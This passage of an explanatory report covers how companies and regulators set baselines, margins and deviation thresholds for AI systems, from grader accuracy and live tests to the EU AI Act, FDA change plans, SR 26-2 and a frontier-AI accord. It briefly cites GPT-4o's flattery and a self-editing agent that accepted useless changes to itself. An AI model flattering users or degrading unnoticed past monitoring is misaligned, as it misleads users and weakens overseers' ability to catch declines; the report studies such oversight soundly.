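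The errors can add up if a system keeps changing itself. *PACE* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edited its own setup. When it kept every edit that seemed to help, 33% to 53% of the accepted edits brought no real gain. In an experiment with a small model and noisy scores, it accepted about 15 edits per run, and its true accuracy fell below its starting level. With a test that remains valid when results are checked continuously, it accepted almost none of those edits and stayed at its baseline. In another experiment, the same test still accepted the one real improvement.

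### Weaknesses that a passing score can hide

A version can meet every minimum and margin and still not be ready. One sign of this is wide variation between runs. The robot study ran the same 100 episodes twice and got the same number of successes, but 22 episodes had a different outcome. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares such behaviour to "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which can pass on one run and fail on another without the program changing.

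A good average can also hide poor results for a subgroup. If 90% of customers write in English and 10% in Polish, an assistant that is right for 95% of the English writers and 60% of the Polish writers has an overall accuracy of 91.5%. Setting a minimum accuracy for each group reveals the problem, but a good version is less likely to pass in every group as the number of groups grows. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each group, and the results are independent, its chance of passing in all eight of eight groups is only 17%. The company therefore has to collect more cases for each group or set separate minimums only for groups where a failure would be serious.

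Sensitivity to small changes is another warning. If replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan" moves the score by six points, a three-point margin on one wording is nearly meaningless. Technical settings can matter even more. Xu, Guo and colleagues compressed one robot model to three-bit precision twice, changing only how the numbers were grouped. The model succeeded in 97% of trials with one grouping and 20% with the other, so approving "the three-bit version" without specifying the grouping would have been a mistake.

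The grader may also be too inaccurate to support a decision. Zeloni and colleagues had two language models check whether 1,200 answers were faithful to their source documents. The cheap model always gave well-formed scores with plausible explanations, yet its AUC was 0.60, barely better than guessing. The stronger model reached 0.78 overall but only 0.62 on legal contracts. The researchers therefore require at least 100 human-labelled cases from the client's field before a grader's scores can block a release.

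The hardest failures to find are those that no indicator measures, such as GPT-4o's flattery. If expert testers report a problem that no test measures, it makes sense to write a test for it before release. Simple records of how the system works may also help. In the case study from *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), the indicator that best exposed severe regressions was how well the system backed its answers with evidence.

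### Which changes still need a live test

Even with a precise test and a good grader, a better score doesn't establish that a change will help real users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, describes how a company can decide when to skip the live A/B test, based on whether earlier changes that scored better offline also did better with users. The company collects past changes that have both offline scores and live test results, corrects for the noise in each, and estimates how likely a new change is to have no benefit or do harm, given its offline score. It releases the change if that probability is at most, say, 10%, drops it if the probability of a benefit is at most 10%, and runs a live test otherwise.

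In Schultzberg's invented example of a support assistant, the offline score predicts the live result fairly well. The company releases changes that gain more than 2.9 points offline and drops those that lose more than 3.0. Even so, 80% of changes fall between these thresholds and still need a live test.

Schultzberg applied the method to real data from 183 headline changes at the news site Upworthy, using a language model to score each headline's clarity and clicks as the live result. The clarity scores were almost unrelated to clicks. The calculated threshold for release was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, which no change could reach, so every change went to a live test. Caution was fairly easy to justify here, since there was little reason to expect clearer headlines to get more clicks.

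Adding graders may not help much. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language models predicted the results of live tests. In an exploratory analysis, their agreement with each other was 0.74 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the actual results was only about 0.2. Sixteen votes contained about as much information as two independent ones.

A grader can also favour one version. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the new version is truly two points better, but the grader recognises 87% of its good answers and 90% of the old version's, so the new version appears 0.25 points worse.

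Schultzberg argues that a company that starts releasing changes on offline results must still send a random share of them to live tests. Otherwise it can't tell whether high offline scores still predict success. Suppose the company would release 50 changes a year this way and tests ten of them live, chosen at random. If its release rule works, about one of the ten should be useless or harmful. Four or more bad changes would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to stop relying on the rule. These live tests take time but add little risk, because the company would otherwise have given the same changes to everybody.

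### Setting thresholds for a system in use

After release, the best deviation threshold depends on what a false alarm and a missed decline cost. Suppose a serious decline is a fall of *d* points and begins in a share *q* of months. A false alarm costs *A*, and missing a decline until the next monthly check costs *H*. If measured values follow a bell curve, the threshold *t* with the lowest average cost is

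*t* = *d*/2 + (SE² / *d*) × ln[(1 − *q*) × *A* / (*q* × *H*)]

Let *d* be five points and *q* be one month in 20. The phone company marks about 940 answers at each date, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. An investigation costs £2,000, and a month of wrong answers about fees costs £38,000. The logarithm is then zero, so the threshold is 2.5 points. If the wrong answers cost ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 1.5 points. The company would then investigate about 16% of normal months instead of 5% and miss about 1% of serious declines instead of 5%.

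Nobody knows *q* exactly, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. If serious declines were twice as common, the first threshold would move only from 2.5 to 2.2 points. The consequences of missed declines and false alarms matter more, which is a reason to distrust ready-made thresholds. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, for example, suggests an alert when the population stability index exceeds 0.25 or when accuracy differs between subgroups by more than 10%. For a small clinic, chance alone could produce either result, while a large hospital might want to know about a three-point gap in a sepsis model.

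The company should fix the threshold before it sees the results, because a manager who learns that accuracy has fallen by 2.7 points can easily find reasons to prefer a limit of three. It should also choose the threshold on one set of data and check it on another. Suppose it sets the alarm just above the largest fall in 20 normal weeks. The false alarm rate for those weeks is zero, but the next normal week has a 1-in-21 chance of a larger fall, which would mean two or three false alarms in the first year or so.

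Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, calls the safer procedure "Calibrate-and-Audit". It applies to models that either give a definite answer or defer the case to someone else. The developer chooses the cut-offs on one dataset, freezes them, and uses a second dataset to estimate how often the model defers and how often its definite answers are wrong. These estimates have valid error bars because the second dataset didn't influence the cut-offs. The second dataset also reveals differences that the original guarantee doesn't cover. Two sets of cut-offs can include the right answer equally often but defer very different numbers of cases.

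One threshold may not be enough. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, recommends setting both warning and stop thresholds and temporarily suspending the system when safety is at risk. The phone company could investigate after a fall of 2.5 points and send all questions about fees to its staff after a fall of six points.

Severe, rare harms require action as soon as one case is confirmed. If the assistant reveals a customer's personal data once in 10,000 conversations and the company checks 500 conversations a week, it will find a case about once every 20 weeks. Many customers could be harmed before a control chart showed a problem. After a single confirmed leak, the company should therefore switch off the assistant's access to customer accounts while somebody investigates. One case is weak evidence that the leak rate has changed, but the company has to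 fix the leak either way. Zeloni and colleagues apply the same principle before release. In their system, a leak of personal data blocks the new version regardless of its average score, even if somebody has mistakenly set that check to information only.

### Matching the response to the cause

An alarm should start an investigation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) borrows a distinction from hospital quality control between *common-cause variation*, the ordinary errors developers expect from the system, and *special-cause variation*, which comes from an unexpected change. It suggests looking for the special cause with a diagram that lists possible explanations by category, such as new patients, new devices or new treatment guidelines.

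It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check. The company can grade stored answers again to see whether the grader has changed, and look for missing inputs and recent updates. The table lists the main causes and the appropriate response to each.

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The test or grader changed | Mark the old answers again and leave the system alone |
| Inputs arrive late or not at all | Repair the data supply |
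| An update made the system worse | Roll back to the previous version |
| Predicted risks are too high or too low, but the ranking is still good | Recalibrate |
| The right answers changed | Give the system new information or retrain it on recent cases |
| The system fails on one kind of case | Restrict it to the others until a new version passes |
| The cause is unknown and the harm is moderate | Restrict the system and keep investigating |
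| The harm is severe and no restriction prevents it | Withdraw the system |

A rollback works only if the company still has the exact old version and that version does better on today's cases.

*Recalibration* adjusts a model's predicted risks without changing the model itself. In the usual method, *p* is the old prediction, *r* is the new one and *a* and *b* are two numbers that the hospital estimates from recent cases:

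ln[*r* / (1 − *r*)] = *a* + *b* × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

With *a* = −0.44 and *b* = 1, a predicted risk of 9% becomes 6%, and one of 20% becomes 14%. A value of *b* below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. As long as *b* is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't fix a model that has become worse at ranking them.

*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of diabetic kidney disease, advises starting with these two numbers and retraining the model partly or fully only if necessary. Feng, Phillips and colleagues also favour simple updates in many cases, because hospitals collect new data slowly and a complex update can fit the noise in a small dataset. Retraining only on recent data can make a model lose what it learned earlier, while retraining on all past data can keep it fitted to conditions that no longer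 exist.

A retrained model is a new version and has to pass the release tests again. Retraining can also make the system worse if the cause of the deviation has been misidentified. When a hospital's alerts look inaccurate because staff have successfully treated the flagged patients, a model retrained on those records will rate such patients as low risk. The pathology review therefore treats retraining as an option after an investigation and advises against retraining automatically after every shift.

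### When to renew a baseline

A slow decline can go unnoticed if the company compares each release only with the previous one. If each release may lose up to two points, accuracy could fall from 92% to 82% over five releases without any of them failing the test. If the company also compared each release with the original 92% and allowed a total loss of three points, the second release would exceed the limit.

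In trials of new drugs, statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for a diagnostic model with a five-point margin. The proposed updates alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity by 2.5 points, each time raising the other by 1.25 points. When the policy compared each update only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell from 79% to 72%. When it compared them with the original, sensitivity stayed at 78%.

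Comparing only with the original has the opposite weakness, because a later version can lose almost everything the model has gained and still pass. In a second simulation, the original had a sensitivity of 70%, and the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better. The final sensitivity was 75% under this policy and 80% when each update was compared with the last approved version. A stricter policy that compared each update with every version approved so far did well in both simulations. However, it slowed progress when updates brought large gains, with an average sensitivity of 75% over the period instead of 77%.

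Comparing each version with both the original and the best version so far is probably enough for most companies. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a total budget for declines, from which the company deducts each one it accepts.

Some events do require a new baseline:

- The company starts using the system for a different purpose or a different group of people.
- The right answers to many of the test questions have changed.
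- The test has leaked, or nearly every version now gets full marks.
- The company has to replace the grader.
- An approved update changes how the system normally behaves, so the early-production values no longer describe it.

An unexplained fall does not justify a new baseline. If the assistant's accuracy drops from 88% to 84% and the company makes 84% the new baseline, the alarms will stop, but customers will still get more wrong answers than before.

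When the company renews a baseline, it should measure the same version of the system with the old and new tests, or mark the same answers with the old and new graders. If the assistant scores 92% on the old test and 87% on the new one, the company can add five points to later results on the new test to compare them with the original results. Each such correction has some error, and the errors accumulate. If each has an independent standard error of one point, a comparison across five renewals has an additional standard error of √5, or about 2.2 points. Keeping the original questions, answers and marks lets the company compare directly with the original baseline, at least where the original answers are still right.

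## What laws and regulators require

So far the phone company has chosen its own tests, margins and thresholds. A company that sells recruitment software in Europe, a maker of patient monitors in the United States or a large American bank also has to satisfy a regulator. None of the regulators below sets a numerical limit on how far performance may fall. They differ in whether anyone outside the company sees the limit it chooses, and in what happens if it doesn't choose one.

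### The EU AI Act

The Act's main testing rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. The phone company's assistant would normally be in neither group. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 have separate rules.

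Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so every customer gets part of the pre-release baseline in writing. Annex IV requires much more detail in the technical documentation, including testing procedures, main characteristics of the test data, and dated and signed test reports. But that documentation is for the authorities, and customers don't normally see it.

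Suppose an employer buys a tool that sorts job applications and has a declared accuracy of 90%. The employer checks 2,000 of the tool's decisions and finds that 86% are right, a difference too large to be due to chance. Without the developer's test questions, the employer can't tell whether the tool has got worse or was always less accurate on applicants like these. The Act also doesn't specify whether a four-point shortfall is acceptable.

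The European Commission's *Recital 74* says that the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under the EU AI Act depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This seems to mean that a system could become inadequate without drifting, because its competitors had improved. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the three terms.

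Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a developer follows one, the authorities presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of applying Article 15 in order to help the people writing the standards. Even a good standard may specify how to measure accuracy but not how much is enough.

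Article 72 requires the developer to follow a written monitoring plan after release, collect performance data throughout the system's life and check that the system still complies with the Act. To check that performance is consistent, the developer must compare it with an earlier measurement. This can be either the pre-release baseline or one from early production, but a drop in performance between testing and real use would count as a decline only against the pre-release baseline.

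A developer who has reason to think that a system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The developer must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A substantial change not foreseen in the original assessment requires a new assessment. These duties all depend on a judgement or an event, not on a measured fall in performance of a particular size.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the deferral of the high-risk rules the amendment's most significant change. These rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) also lists a grace period for post-market monitoring.

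### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale. Retraining the device's model can require another submission. To avoid this, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes and their effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.

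StarFish Medical, a device consultancy, says the plan must include acceptance criteria fixed in advance. In one of the FDA's examples, an intensive care monitor raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a preset non-inferiority margin. The manufacturer proposes the margin, and the FDA reviews it before authorising the plan.

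A margin like this also determines how much data the manufacturer needs. Suppose the margin is three points, and the old and new versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 6% of the patients who become unstable. For an 80% chance of passing at the usual 5% level, the manufacturer needs data from about 400 patients who become unstable. With only 50, it will rarely pass, and so will rarely be able to use its permission.

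The plan should also name the version that each update has to match, to prevent the gradual decline that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal consequences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer needs no further approval for a change that is consistent with the plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points to a flowchart and six scenarios in the guidance that show when a change needs a new submission.

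These plans cover changes that the manufacturer makes, so they don't help when the device stays the same but patients or treatments change. The FDA addressed that problem in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after release.

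Later in 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure performance in real use. It wrote that the usual tests before release may provide a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior" in changing conditions. Its questions included what should trigger a closer evaluation and how companies define a decline in performance, which suggests that it had no settled answers. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's device centre planned to finalise the January 2025 draft. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of lower-priority planned guidance.

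Manufacturers must already report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports are a poor way to detect a slow fall in sensitivity, because a nurse who gets no alarm may never learn that the monitor should have given one.

### Banks in the United States

For 15 years, the main guidance for American banks on managing model risk was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

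The new guidance describes almost the whole process of comparing a model with its baseline. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, including on data from a different period. If the bank urgently needs the model and has no time to validate it first, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with real outcomes. If the differences persistently exceed the bank's "established performance thresholds", it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to models that the bank buys, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

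However, the bank sets the thresholds itself and can decide how often to check. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing depend on the model. SR 26-2 also "does not set forth enforceable standards", and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank with no threshold for its mortgage model may therefore face no criticism from its regulator until the model has caused losses.

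SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a model used to decide whether a customer gets a loan, but not a chatbot used to explain the decision. Only the bank's general risk policies apply to the chatbot. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use generative AI and AI agents.

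### The NIST framework and the White House accord

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023, and organisations in any industry can use it voluntarily. Its 72 items, listed in Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), include measuring performance under conditions similar to real use, documenting the results, monitoring the system in production, and having a way to switch it off if its results are inconsistent with its intended use. The framework does not specify a baseline or a deviation threshold, and each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. NIST's later report on monitoring, NIST AI 800-4, listed baselines and thresholds as gaps.

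The companies with the most capable models made a separate commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in relation to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats.
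- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some with the government in December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

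The accord doesn't specify baselines or deviation thresholds either, which limits what the audits can establish. Suppose a company raises an alarm only when its model's rate of harmful answers triples. An auditor could confirm that the monitoring program runs every day and that the right people receive its reports, even if the rate had doubled without setting off an alarm. To discover the problem, the auditor would have to ask why the company chose that threshold, which the accord does not require. The internal standards due in January could include thresholds, but each company will write its own.

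The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce them.

### How the rules compare

| | Measured before release | Compared afterwards | What triggers action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, declared to customers, and robustness | Performance in use with the Act's requirements | Non-compliance, a serious incident or an unforeseen substantial change | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
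| FDA, medical devices | Safety and effectiveness | Planned updates with criteria set in advance | A failed criterion or a change outside the plan | Approval is binding, the guidance is not |
| US banks, SR 26-2 | Whether the model performs as expected | Predictions with outcomes | A persistent deviation beyond the bank's own threshold | Not enforceable |
| NIST framework | Performance in conditions like real use | Behaviour in production, with no set baseline | Results inconsistent with the intended use | Voluntary |
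| White House accord | Capabilities and alignment | No comparison specified | A problem that staff or auditors find | Voluntary |

SR 26-2 comes closest to the kind of threshold described in the previous section, but banks don't have to follow it. EU law will impose the strongest duty to publish a baseline value, but it sets no limit on how far a system can move from that value. Only the FDA's change control plans let a regulator see the developer's chosen limit before anyone relies on it, and they apply only to planned changes.

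### Who should set the threshold

The best argument for letting developers set the number is that the right number varies. SR 26-2 points out that similar models at two banks can present different risks. In hospitals, the revised sepsis model needed a much higher alert level at Emory than at Michigan, so a single national limit would have been wrong for at least one of them. Applying the same cut-offs for the population stability index everywhere can also mislead small lenders.

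Tests of language models also go out of date faster than laws do. If a law in 2025 had required coding agents to keep a minimum score on SWE-bench Verified, companies would now have to maintain that score on a test with many faulty tasks and leaked answers. They would also have had a strong reason to train their models on similar tasks.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord's approach to self-regulation a positive step in many ways, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Trump argued, more practically, that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. This is a good reason to involve developers in choosing the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone what counts as passing.

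The main argument against leaving the choice to developers is that the company setting the threshold loses money if it withdraws a product, while its users bear much of the harm if it doesn't. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, makes this point about frontier AI and calls for regulation and legal liability. A company can get the balance wrong without bad intentions. Anthropic, for example, accepted the small loss from lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort, but its users objected to it.

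A company that sets its own rules can also make them easy to pass by collecting too little data to detect a drop in performance. And if every company chooses its own indicators, customers can't compare two suppliers that both report their systems are within limits.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes furthest of these proposals. It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for government standards for safety and robustness. These standards would build on methods the industry already uses, but the government would keep authority over the requirements.

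A reasonable middle position is for a regulator to let the developer choose the indicators and the threshold, but require it to record them before release, justify them to someone independent, and collect enough data to detect a fall as large as the threshold. Different products could then have different thresholds, but no company could loosen its threshold after seeing a bad result. The FDA does roughly this for planned updates.

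Extending this kind of regulation to language models would be harder because their developers change them so often. Anthropic's brevity instruction was in Claude Code for only four days, and no regulator could review each change that quickly. A plan approved in advance could have allowed such edits if each one first passed a broad set of tests with a fixed margin. Someone would still have had to check that the tests were broad enough, since the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the instruction found nothing wrong.
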